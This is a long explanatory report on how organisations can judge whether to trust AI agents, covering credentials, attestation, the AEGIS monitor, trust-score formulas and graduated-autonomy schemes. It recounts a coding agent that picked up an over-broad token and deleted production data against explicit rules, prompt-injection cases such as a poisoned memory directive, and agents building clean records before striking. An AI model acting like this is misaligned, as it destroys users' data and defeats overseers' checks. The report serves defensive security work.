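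The thieves ran their own software and presented Drift's tokens, so they didn't have to trick Drift's language model. Some connections came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic starts, and one program used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Whoever runs a program can set this name, so more careful thieves could have copied Drift's. Faking Drift's network address would have been harder.

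The other company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports founder Jer Crane's account of what happened. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It then deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the agent's configuration.

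Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the incident. On the user's machine, the agent found a long-lived token that gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

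Crane and Railway each had reason to blame the other, but they agree that the token was valid and that nobody asked for the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, calls the list a confession. The list is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any action. It also came after the deletion, too late for a policy engine to use.

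### Credentials and delegated authority

A credential proves that the requester holds a secret, such as a token or a private key, but not how the requester got it. Intruders took Drift's tokens by the end of June and could still use them on 8 August, at least 39 days later. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, unless the intruders also had a refresh token, which an application uses to get new access tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both access and refresh tokens.

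An organisation can tie a token to a key that never leaves the agent's machine, so a copy of the token doesn't work elsewhere. This would stop a thief with a stolen token but not a hijacked agent, which uses the real key on the real machine. An agent can also change the evidence by picking up a stronger credential than its user meant it to have, as Cursor did.

Delegated authority is evidence that a particular person allowed the agent to do a particular thing. For example, a signed record might show that an employee authorised an agent to read one customer's file until 5 p.m. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed delegations with limits on scope and duration. It also proposes credentials that an authority issues for one task and that expire when the task ends.

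Such a record proves that someone approved the limits, but not that a request within them serves that person's purpose. It goes out of date when the task ends or the person loses their own permissions. The agent can't alter a signed record, but an attacker or a confusing form may lead the person to approve too much. Abdelwahab says Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which scope to choose, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

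The PocketOS token also shows that holding a permission is different from being given it for the task. The token allowed deletion anywhere in the account, but there was no record of anyone granting the agent that power for a staging task. An engine that checks only whether the token permits deletion ignores this difference.

### Attestation, model version and test results

In ordinary software attestation, a secure chip or similar component measures the program on a machine and signs the result, and a verifier compares the measurement with a list of approved measurements. This proves which program was running when the measurement was taken. It would probably have exposed the Drift thieves, because their Python script was a different program from Drift. It would have proved nothing useful about Cursor, which was the genuine program running on its user's own machine.

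An attacker can't easily forge a signed measurement of an agent's program without the signing key, but the measurement goes out of date as soon as someone later changes the program or takes control of it. Many agents also send their text to a model on another company's servers, which a measurement of the local program doesn't cover.

The policy engine therefore needs separate evidence of the model and its version, which is often just the provider's word. This evidence is mainly useful for showing which test results apply, since results for one version are weak evidence about the next. The engine needs evidence of the agent's instructions and tools for the same reason, because a model that is safe with a read-only tool may not be safe with one that can delete. Even an accurate version number doesn't establish that the agent will behave well. Crane said PocketOS was running the best model the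 industry sells.

Test results show how an agent behaved in a particular configuration on particular cases. Suppose an organisation runs 200 different prompt injection tests and the agent resists them all. The true failure rate on attacks of that kind could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If the agent reads 1,000 documents a day and one of them contains such an attack, that rate would mean one hijacking about every 67 days.

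That estimate is optimistic if attackers can study the tests. They can look for wording the tests left out, so the results become less reliable over time even if the agent stays the same. The developer can also tune the agent to pass. An organisation gets better evidence from tests it keeps private and renews, especially if they use the tools and permissions the agent will have at work.

### What the agent has read

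A record of where the text in an agent's context came from shows who could have inserted an instruction, but not whether anyone did. Even if the record shows that a colleague supplied a document, the document may be unsafe, because the colleague may have forwarded it from someone else. *Attestation is All You Need* describes this problem on shared research computers, where scientists trust the files in a common project folder and an attacker with access to the folder can plant instructions in them.

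This evidence doesn't become safer with time, because once an agent has read a hostile file, the text can influence every later step until the software clears the context. Clearing the context may not be enough if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an uploaded file contains a disguised comment telling the agent always to schedule meetings for John Doe without confirmation. The agent stores this as a directive. Days later, when someone mentions that John Doe needs a meeting, the agent retrieves the directive and follows it.

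Huang and colleagues record a source and a trust value with each item in memory. This works only if the software around the agent keeps these labels attached. If the agent summarises a stranger's file and saves the summary as its own note, the note may include the stranger's instruction without the warning about where it came from.

### Whether the action fits the task

The easiest way to catch the PocketOS deletion is to compare the action with the task, because work on a test copy gives no reason to delete production data. This comparison can prove whether an action is inside a declared boundary, but not whether an action inside it is right. For example, an agent with permission to edit one file can still put something false in it.

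The most developed example is AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need*. The paper calls its method "behavioural attestation", although AEGIS checks what an agent does and not which program is running. It works on clusters of computers that many researchers share, as follows:

1. Each agent gets a profile of allowed behaviour for its job. The profile covers files, network connections, tools, running time and memory, and the movement of data between projects. A user can write the profile, adapt a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description.
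2. A monitor inside each computer's operating system records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, makes a connection, sends data or starts a program. By default it sends a signed report every second.
3. A central verifier compares the reports with the profile. It also looks across agents, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a location and another soon reads from it when their profiles don't allow this.
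4. The verifier gives one of five verdicts, from compliant to critical. Depending on the verdict, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes the credentials.

AEGIS uses graded responses but no trust score. Each rule in the profile is a yes-or-no condition, and the response depends on how serious the violation is.

The researchers tried four attacks on a real machine, three times each. In three of the attacks, they hid instructions in a shared file, in a temporary folder used by another person's job, or in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, agents cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected the attack every time, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay depends mostly on the reporting interval, and it rose to five seconds when reports came every ten seconds.

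The researchers also replayed the four attacks against other defences. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two, while a system that assessed each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

These results support the idea, but they come from only four attacks. When the researchers switched off any one of four specialised checks, the attack it matched got through. This is good evidence that the checks work on the attacks they suit, but poor evidence of how they would handle others. One check, for example, searches for the text of known injections, which an attacker could reword.

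AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions. If those actions were independent samples of normal work, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%. An agent that takes 1,000 legitimate actions a day might then set off up to about 70 false alarms, which would wear out a reviewer.

The half-second delay matters more for some harms than others. Between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the system before AEGIS detected the attacks. That is tiny for a scientific dataset, but enough to hold a 40-character cloud key. A deletion can also finish within half a second. AEGIS might have detected Cursor opening a file that contained a token, if the profile excluded that file, but it might not have stopped the next request in time. For irreversible actions, the enforcement point needs to compare the action with the task before the action happens. The paper suggests stronger checks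 of this sort for selected resources.

The comparison also depends on the profile being accurate. If a language model derives the profile from a task description, an attacker who can edit the description can widen the boundary. The paper recommends human review where the stakes are high. The agent's stated reason for an action shouldn't count towards the comparison, because a hijacked agent can write a convincing one.

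### Past behaviour, and what each check would have caught

Past behaviour shows how an agent handled earlier tasks and inputs, so it can reveal an agent that often makes mistakes. This evidence becomes outdated as soon as someone changes the model or its tools, and an attacker who controls an agent can make it behave well for a while to build a good record. Even a long clean record is weak evidence of how an honest agent will act the first time it reads a hostile file.

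Here is how the main kinds of evidence would probably have looked in the two incidents and in the earlier example of an agent that reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to send out the staff list.

| Evidence | Drift tokens | PocketOS deletion | Poisoned CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Software attestation | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Model version and tests | Doesn't apply | Passes | Passes |
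| Source of the text | Doesn't apply | Passes | Gives a warning |
| Past behaviour | Warns if the exports are unusual | Passes | Passes |
| Fit between action and task | Fails if the limits exclude bulk exports | Fails | Fails |

Attestation would have caught only the Drift thieves, and they could have passed it by running their queries from Salesloft's own servers. Whether the action fits the task is the only check in the table that could have caught all three cases, so it is the best candidate for a veto. But someone has to write the limits narrowly enough, because a limit such as "may use the Salesforce database" would have allowed every Drift query.

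The table also shows why a single list of weights won't suit every threat. For example, a valid credential is almost no evidence that an agent hasn't been hijacked, but an expired or revoked one should still block the request.

### The four-part sum in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*

Huang and colleagues propose a trust score for agents with four parts:

T = α × B + β × R + γ × H + δ × C

B is recent behaviour, measured as the average similarity between the agent's last few actions and the expected ones. R is reputation, which comes from assessments by other agents and users. H is historical performance, and C is compliance with policies and regulations. The four weights add up to 1.

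These parts overlap a great deal. If an agent exports a database against policy, the export lowers B because it differs from the expected action, C because it breaks a rule, and H because it becomes part of the agent's history. R may also fall if other agents notice. Similarly, a long run of harmless work can raise all four parts without providing four kinds of evidence. None of them directly measures what the agent has just read or what it's asking to do now.

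The paper says an organisation can adjust the weights to its requirements but gives no method for choosing them. The choice can make a large difference. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 acceptable actions and an attacker then takes it over. Let B be the share of acceptable actions among the last 20, and let H and C each be the share among the last 1,000. Other agents notice nothing, so R stays at 0.95. The engine grants a request if T is above 0.8, a threshold from one of the paper's example policies.

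With equal weights, after k bad actions (up to 20) the score is:

T = 0.25 × (1 − k/20) + 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (1 − k/1,000) = 0.9875 − 0.013k

After 14 bad actions T is still 0.8055, so the engine grants a fifteenth. The score falls below the threshold only after that one. Other weights give very different results.

| Weight of recent behaviour | Weight of each other part | Bad actions granted |
|---|---|---|
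| 0.70 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 15 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 142 |

Even the strictest version would have been too slow for PocketOS, where one action did the damage. Putting more weight on B also makes the score fluctuate when an agent starts an unfamiliar but legitimate task. B also depends on a list of "expected" actions, and deciding what belongs on that list is much of the difficulty.

Huang and colleagues sensibly combine the summed score with other conditions, though the score itself is the weak part. Their example policy lets an agent process documents only if its score is above 0.8, it holds a certain credential, the time is within its authorised hours, and its clearance covers the data. All four conditions must hold, so a high score can't make up for a missing credential.

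A related problem is that the paper's security proof assumes that layers of defence fail independently. It multiplies the chances that each layer will miss an attack, so three layers that each catch 90% of attacks would together miss only 1 in 1,000. If all three read the same activity log and have the same blind spot, they could miss as many as 1 in 10.

### What NIST's guidance asks for

Organisations can't take the weights from NIST either, because its 2020 zero-trust guidance (Rose and colleagues) leaves them to the organisation or its vendor. A short passage in the guidance covers software agents that help to run a network. It treats how these agents authenticate as an open issue, and warns that they may face weaker checks than people do, such as an API key (a fixed secret that a program sends with each request) where a person would need multifactor authentication. Six years later, a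 single token from a file was enough to delete PocketOS's data.

Biometric Update describes ten NIST principles for agent identity. Most are requirements that an agent either meets or doesn't, and the report mentions no weights for them.

Giving each agent its own identity would have helped Railway. Abdelwahab says Railway's interface treated the agent's request exactly like one from a person's command line or an automated script. If the agent had used its own credential, Railway could have applied a stricter rule to it, such as a delay before any deletion, without slowing everyone else down.

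### An example weighting for a refund agent

Suppose a shop's AI agent answers customers' messages, reads their records and issues refunds. All the numbers in the following profile are invented for illustration, and a real shop would need to replace them with its own.

The policy engine checks the vetoes first. A request that fails any of them goes no further.

| Veto | Reading a record | Issuing a refund |
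|---|---|---|
| Credential | Valid and less than an hour old | The same |
| Delegated authority | Covers this customer's open case | Covers this case and sets a maximum refund |
| Attestation and version | Approved program, model, instructions and tools | The same, with another check before each refund |
| Test results | Passed tests for leaking records | Also passed tests for refund fraud |
| Facts about the order | None | No more than the customer paid, and only to the original card |

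Ordinary software can check all of these without using a language model. Every row except the credential row adds a condition for refunds that doesn't apply to reading a record. The added conditions reflect the greater risk, since reading one record exposes one customer, while a refund moves money and a hijacked agent could issue many of them.

If the request passes, the engine estimates the odds that the session is sound. It expresses the odds in points, the base-2 logarithms from the discussion of likelihood ratios, so each extra point doubles the odds. Suppose we estimate odds of 128 to 1 for this version of the agent from past sessions and tests. Every session then starts with 7 points. Test results and past behaviour belong in this starting figure because they are the same for every session, whatever the agent has just read.

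The engine then adds a weight for each signal in the current session. The percentages are the shares of sound sessions and of hijacked sessions that show the signal, and the weights are rounded to whole points.

| Signal | Sound | Hijacked | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has read only text from staff | 40% | 5% | +3 |
| Agent has also read a customer's message | 50% | 55% | 0 |
| Agent has also read an outside file or web page | 10% | 40% | −2 |
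| Unusually many requests today | 2% | 16% | −3 |
| Refunds only: warehouse has recorded a return | 80% | 5% | +4 |
| Refunds only: no recorded return | 20% | 95% | −2 |

The thresholds come from costs. Suppose granting a legitimate request automatically saves the shop 0.5 in staff time. If a leaked record costs 16 on average, the odds that a request is legitimate must be at least 16 / 0.5 = 32 to 1, or 5 points, before the agent may read a record. If a bad refund costs 128, the odds must be at least 256 to 1, or 8 points. The agent starts with 7 points, which is enough to read a record but not to issue a refund, so a refund always needs some evidence in its favour.

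| Session | Reading | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message, recorded return | 7, allow | 11, allow |
| Customer's message, no recorded return | 7, allow | 5, ask a person |
| Outside file, recorded return | 5, allow | 9, allow |
| Outside file, no recorded return | 5, allow | 3, ask a person |
| Outside file, no recorded return, unusually many requests | 2, refuse | 0, refuse |

An outside file doesn't stop a refund by itself, which matters because customers often send photographs of damaged goods. But it does mean that fewer or weaker other warning signs are enough to stop the refund. If customers who return goods also tend to attach files, the two signals aren't independent, and the shop needs to adjust their combined weight.

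The recorded return counts for more than any other evidence, so the agent should not be able to create that record. If the agent can mark an item as returned, a hijacked agent can give itself 4 points before asking for the refund. The record should come from a warehouse scanner, through a system that the agent can read but not change.

Fraudsters may also adapt, for example by sending their hidden instructions only after a genuine return. If this raised the share of hijacked refund requests with a recorded return from 5% to 40%, the weight of a return would fall from +4 to +1. A refund after an outside file would then score 6 instead of 9, and the engine would send it to a person. If the shop never updated the weight, the engine would keep approving these refunds automatically.

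The shop might start a new version of the model at 5 points instead of 7, because it has tests for the new version but no record of its work. The new version could still read records for ordinary messages, and it would have 9 points for refunding a recorded return, enough to do so. After opening an outside file, though, it would have 3 points for reading records and 7 for the same refund, so it would need a person's approval for either.

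## How should an agent's record raise or lower its trust?

The refund agent's starting figure of 7 points came from past sessions and tests. After the agent has worked for another month, the shop has more sessions to count and needs a rule for updating the figure. Several rules are in use, and they can give very different scores for the same history.

### Counting successes and failures

The beta rule uses only the number of good and bad outcomes. After s successes and f failures, the score is

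(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this rule for online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other. The score is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the outcomes so far. An agent with no record starts at 0.5, and an agent with seven successes and one failure scores 8/10 = 0.80. Subjective logic gives the same result for these counts at a base rate of 0.5.

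| Successes so far | Score | Score after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 998 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The longer an agent's record, the less one failure changes its score. This makes sense if the agent has a fixed failure rate, because one failure in 999 tasks is good evidence that it rarely fails. The plain rule gives a score of 0.998 for 1,000 successes and one failure, and 0.92 for ten successes and no failures. Schachter's newsletter post *Earned Autonomy* wrongly puts both scores near 0.99 and claims that the rule can hardly distinguish the two records.

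The rule's main weakness is that it reacts slowly when an agent changes. If an attacker takes over the agent that has 998 successes, its score falls below 0.80 only after 249 failures in a row.

One remedy is to count failures more heavily. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence for groups of cooperating AI agents, multiplies each unsafe act by a large penalty, so that trust rises slowly and falls fast. If an unsafe act counts as 50 failures, the score of an agent with eight successes drops from 0.90 to 0.15 after one unsafe act. But the score of an agent with 998 successes drops only to 0.95, and it takes five unsafe acts to bring it below 0.80. With a fixed penalty, an agent with a long record can therefore commit several unsafe acts and still keep a high score, unless old successes lose weight over time.

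### Moving averages and fading evidence

A moving average gives old results less weight automatically. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skillsets on the Chain*, use one for agents that share packaged skills through a blockchain. A checker compares what each submitted skill claims to do with what it does, and gives a result between 0 and 1. The agent's score then becomes

new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × latest result

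where ρ is what the paper calls the credit inertia factor. With an inertia of 0.9, for example, an agent with a perfect score falls to 0.90 after one total failure and 0.81 after two. The drop is the same whether it has 10 earlier successes or 10,000. After seven total failures in a row, its score is below 0.5. Recovery is slower, since the agent needs 22 perfect results to get from 0.90 back to 0.99.

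The order of results matters too. Two failures in a row lower a perfect score to 0.81, but if ten successes separate them, the score never goes below 0.87. The beta rule gives the same final score in both cases. It is useful for a score to react more strongly to clustered failures, because they may mean that something about the agent has changed. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that language models that could pay to check a teammate's work also lost more trust when failures were clustered than when the same number were spread out. The models regained trust more slowly than they had formed it.

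*Skillsets on the Chain* describes a system that can blacklist an agent's key or confiscate its deposited credits if the agent's score falls below a set limit. In a test with 50 AI models, its checker caught all 10 dishonest ones. The experiments don't test the agent score, so they don't show how well the score predicts what an agent will do next.

The beta rule can also be adjusted to give older outcomes less weight. Jøsang and Ismail do this by multiplying the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new outcome arrives. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with five successes followed by one failure. Without forgetting, the failure lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, the score falls from 0.75 to just under 0.50, so a single failure almost cancels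 five successes.

Forgetting also limits how high an agent's score can go. With a factor of 0.9, the record never counts for more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 observations. (ElSalamouny and colleagues say eight, but their formula gives ten.) The highest possible score is then 11/12, or about 0.92, so an agent could work perfectly for years and still not reach a threshold of 0.99. Reaching that threshold requires a factor of about 0.99, which lets the record count for up to 100 observations.

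The right forgetting factor depends on how often the agent's behaviour changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues note that forgetting is wrong for something with a fixed success rate, because it throws away good evidence. It can help when behaviour switches between states that an observer can't see. In one of their examples, the first state is stable and mostly produces successes, while the second produces failures 95% of the time. A hijacked agent has made this kind of switch. A fading record can reflect the switch sooner than a full one, but only after the bad results start.

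### When an agent is idle

These forgetting rules update only when a new result arrives, so an idle agent keeps its score indefinitely. Huang and colleagues, who propose the four-part sum for trust in agents, also make the total shrink with time:

trust after t days = trust now × e^(−λt)

The constant λ sets how fast trust decays. The stated reason for the decay is that past good behaviour should not hide present malicious activity. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies a similar rule to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can install. In its simulation, at the default decay rate of 0.01 per day, an abandoned skill that started at 0.85 dropped to 0.35 after 90 days and 0.14 after 180, while skills with weekly updates stayed above 0.70.

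Alternatively, the score can drift back to a newcomer's value. Schachter's system does this, on the grounds that an inactive record should return to uncertainty. The comparison below applies both methods to a good record and a bad one at the same speed, with newcomers starting at 0.5.

| Days idle | Good record, towards 0 | Good record, towards 0.5 | Bad record, towards 0 | Bad record, towards 0.5 |
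|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 180 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

If scores decay towards zero, an inactive agent loses trust as if it had behaved badly. After 53 days, the agent with the good record scores lower than an agent with no record, so its owner would do better to re-register it under a new name. The score also stops being a probability, since nothing has happened to suggest that the agent now fails 86% of the time.

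Decay towards the starting value is statistically sounder, but it lets a bad score recover while the agent does nothing. An agent with a score of 0.20 that stays idle for 180 days ends up with more than double that score. A policy can avoid both problems by giving successes less weight as they age while keeping serious failures on record until someone has found and fixed the cause.

Neither kind of decay does much to lower the score of a hijacked agent that stays busy, because its routine work keeps adding new successes.

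### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^1,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, the agent could therefore still fail in up to 0.3% of tasks. For any long record without failures, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same upper limit.

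| Clean tasks | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The beta rule gives the agent with 1,000 clean tasks a score of 0.999, just enough to meet the threshold the cost formula set for changing a salary. But that threshold allows only one bad request in 1,000, and the agent's real failure rate could be three in 1,000. An organisation needs about 3,000 clean tasks to be 95% confident that the agent meets the threshold.

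Even this assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. If one document in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, there is a 37% chance that an agent has encountered none after reading 1,000 documents. If it has encountered and resisted one, its record against such attacks is a single success, and it could still fall for up to 95% of them. Similarly, 1,000 successful file edits are almost no evidence of how the agent will handle its first request to delete a database.

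For irreversible actions, the record an agent needs quickly becomes impractically long. Suppose a correct deletion gains 10 and a wrong one loses 10 million. Under the cost formula, about one wrong deletion in a million is then acceptable. To show that its error rate is this low, the agent would need about 3 million deletions without an error, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. If a delay makes most deletions recoverable and reduces the loss to 10,000, the agent needs only about 3,000, which take three days. Railway's 48-hour delay, which it extended to its API after the PocketOS incident, therefore does far more to justify letting an agent delete data than a longer record could.

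Lowering an agent's trust after it deletes data protects only the data that is left. At Amazon, fixed rules prohibit agents from taking destructive actions, whatever their record, according to TNW's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Amazon also sets maximum privileges for each agent and a narrower policy for each task.

### AWS's graduated autonomy

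AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme in which an agent starts with few permissions and gains more as its record improves. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells the platform that the scheme runs on, and the post reports no results.

The scheme gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, and this score determines the agent's tier. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each.

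| Tier | Score range | Score for promotion into it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | – | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write, but a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. It moves up only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window. It moves down as soon as its safety score drops below a separate minimum or the system detects a prompt injection. The scores for entering and losing a tier are 5 points apart.

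The separate minimum for safety is essential because an agent with 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 80, which is in the range for T3. If safety is the share of safe actions in the window, one unsafe action out of 50 lowers the overall score by only 0.4 points. The minimum may react slowly too. The post gives no value for it, but if it is 90, an agent can take five unsafe actions out of 50 before the sixth triggers a demotion.

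Fifty actions is also a short record, since a clean run of that length is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The post sets no minimum time either, so if each promotion takes 50 actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could go from T1 to T4 in under four hours. Its T1 record would include only reading and listing, so it would make its first write with no record of writing. Human approval makes up for this for high-risk actions, but only while the agent is at T2.

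The scheme has other protections that don't depend on a long record. A gateway outside the agent checks every tool call and hides forbidden tools from the agent. If people reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't go above 70. The system also mixes test cases with known answers into live traffic, and checks whether the agent uses the right tools in the right order. An operator can block all tool calls with one command, which usually takes effect within seconds.

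These parts may well be more valuable than the score, because a gateway can stop an action before it happens, while the score mainly affects what the agent may do next. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* notes that agents carry out sequences of actions at machine speed, which leaves little time between the first bad action and the last.

### The Agentic Trust Framework

The Cloud Security Alliance's framework also grants autonomy in four levels, each named after a job, but it relies more on time in service and human approval than on a running score.

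| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions, each of which needs a person's approval | 4 weeks |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Act independently within one area | – |

For each promotion, an agent must pass five gates, which cover performance, security, business value, incidents and approval by the people responsible. A Junior agent can become Senior only if more than 95% of its recommendations are accepted. A Senior agent can become Principal only if it has more than 99% accuracy and no critical incidents in its eight weeks at that level. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent.

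The waiting periods give people time to notice problems, but the number of weeks is a poor measure of how much evidence an agent has produced. An agent that does three tasks a week has completed only 24 after eight weeks. Even if none of them failed, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%. An organisation could require both a minimum time and a minimum number of tasks of the kind the promotion would allow.

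Suppose a Junior agent makes 200 recommendations a day and people reject 4% of them, which satisfies the 95% rule. Once the agent is Senior, it might carry out eight actions a day that a person would previously have stopped. Acceptance also depends on the reviewer, so an agent's record can improve without its work improving if tired reviewers approve nearly everything.

Security testing comes late for the risks involved. The framework requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, only for promotion to Principal. Senior agents already act without prior approval, and the framework lists automated refunds among their uses. A shop should run such tests before promoting its refund agent to Senior.

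The only result is an example from one unnamed healthcare IT team. The team introduced an agent after a near-miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges. The agent spent two weeks as an Intern, then became a Junior. By the end of the first month, people had approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The account doesn't include the number of recommendations or a comparison with another method. It also doesn't cover the agent beyond Junior, so it provides no evidence about agents that act without approval. Josh Woodruff, who wrote the post, runs a company that offers help with adopting the framework.

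The job titles can also mislead because, as Amazon security executive Brandwine told TNW, agents don't fear losing a job. Demotion limits what an agent can do but is unlikely to deter it.

### Good behaviour before an attack

Anyone who knows how a record earns trust can build one on purpose. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious, and the sale fell through just before completion. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that the owner of a good reputation can cash it in through one large fraud.

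The attack on xz Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems, took more patience. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes for more than two years, became a maintainer, and then put a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's machines, in two releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 while looking into slow logins. A trust score based on accepted changes would have been near its highest just before the first harmful release.

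Software can do this much faster than a person. An agent that handles 1,000 small tasks an hour could have a beta score of 0.999 within a few hours. A good record may also lead other agents to check its work less. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, the more capable models reduced their checks on a proven partner by roughly 60% to 85%. That saved effort when the partner was reliable, and models that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. But a partner planning one harmful act would do best to wait until the checks have dropped.

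*DynaTrust* addresses sleeper agents, which behave well until something triggers them. It penalizes the first confirmed violation so heavily that the agent will find it hard to regain influence, but that violation still goes through unless something else stops it. The penalty is therefore enough to limit a slow theft of data, where the first few records matter little, but it comes too late to stop a single large payment.

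Weighting by value helps more with payments. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on expensive transactions, so that many trivial ones can't dominate a rating. Suppose an agent handles 200 correct refunds of 5 each and then asks to pay out 5,000. A plain count gives it a score of 0.995. If every 100 in value counts as one success, the same 200 refunds count as only 10 successes, and the score is 0.92. To reach 0.99, the agent would have to handle correct refunds worth 9,800 in total.

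On eBay, sellers need effort and stock to build a record of honest sales, which makes fraud more expensive. A malicious agent that pays refunds with the shop's money can build a good record by acting honestly for a while, at no loss to itself. The shop can limit this risk by keeping a separate record for each type and size of task, as Schachter's system does for categories of work, and by requiring a person to approve any payment much larger than those in the record.

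An attacker who hijacks an honest agent can use its existing record instead of building one. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens inherited whatever standing Drift had with its customers. That history was genuine, so making trust slower to earn would not have helped. Organisations need checks on the action itself that apply equally to new agents and those with perfect records.

The same is true of people. Freund reported that part of the xz Utils backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the public source code. Comparing the two could have shown the difference, no matter who had prepared the release.

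### New identities after a bad record

An agent with a bad record can come back under a new name, and how much it gains depends on how much trust new agents start with. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a system that protects memory shared between agents, starts every agent at the maximum score of 1.0 and blocks it from writing or deleting once the score falls below 0.3. A blocked agent that gets a new identity is therefore fully trusted again. It would return at 0.5 with the beta rule, and at T1 in AWS's scheme, where it could only read and list.

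The high starting score also lets attackers misbehave many times before they lose access. In *SuperLocalMemory*, flagged content lowers an agent's score by 0.03, and the effect of each signal shrinks as the agent's history grows. A new agent could submit 27 flagged items in a row before losing write access. An agent with 1,000 signals in its history and a score of 1.0 could submit about 290. An agent can also offset each flagged item with two verified recalls, which raise the score by 0.015 each.

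Starting new agents at a low trust score means an agent with a bad record gains less by taking a new name, but it also restricts honest newcomers for a long time. Tying the record to something harder to replace than a name reduces this conflict. The Cloud Security Alliance requires each agent to have a permanent identifier and a documented owner, so an organisation could respond to one agent's serious failure by lowering the scores of all agents from the same owner. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes trust tiers for agents across the internet and ways to verify an agent's identity. It is an individual draft that no standards body has adopted.

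Within a single company, an agent usually can't give itself a new identity, because administrators issue identities. A more likely problem is that a team in a hurry redeploys a demoted agent under another name.

### Records after a model update

When a developer changes an agent's model, instructions or tools, the agent's existing record describes the earlier version. Schachter says a forgetting factor makes the score respond within weeks of an update that makes the agent worse. In those weeks, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could take many thousands of actions with the wrong permissions.

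In AWS's scheme, each change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers tests before release, including prompt injections and requests to leak data. A single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. If safety drops later, the system demotes the agent and restores the last stable version. In its post, AWS doesn't say that a new version has to earn its tier again, so an update that passes the tests may start with full access.

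Tests can't fully replace a record from real work, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

An organisation could keep part of the old record. Suppose the old version had 1,000 successes and no failures, and the new version fails 5 of its first 20 tasks. The beta score is still 0.99 if the full record carries over, 0.95 if a tenth of it does, and 0.73 if the record starts again from zero. The new version's success rate is 0.75, so the fresh start gives by far the best estimate. But if the new version had succeeded in all 20 tasks, a fresh start would give it only 0.95, and it would have to work under tighter limits until its own record was long enough.

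## How far should trust pass between agents and tools?

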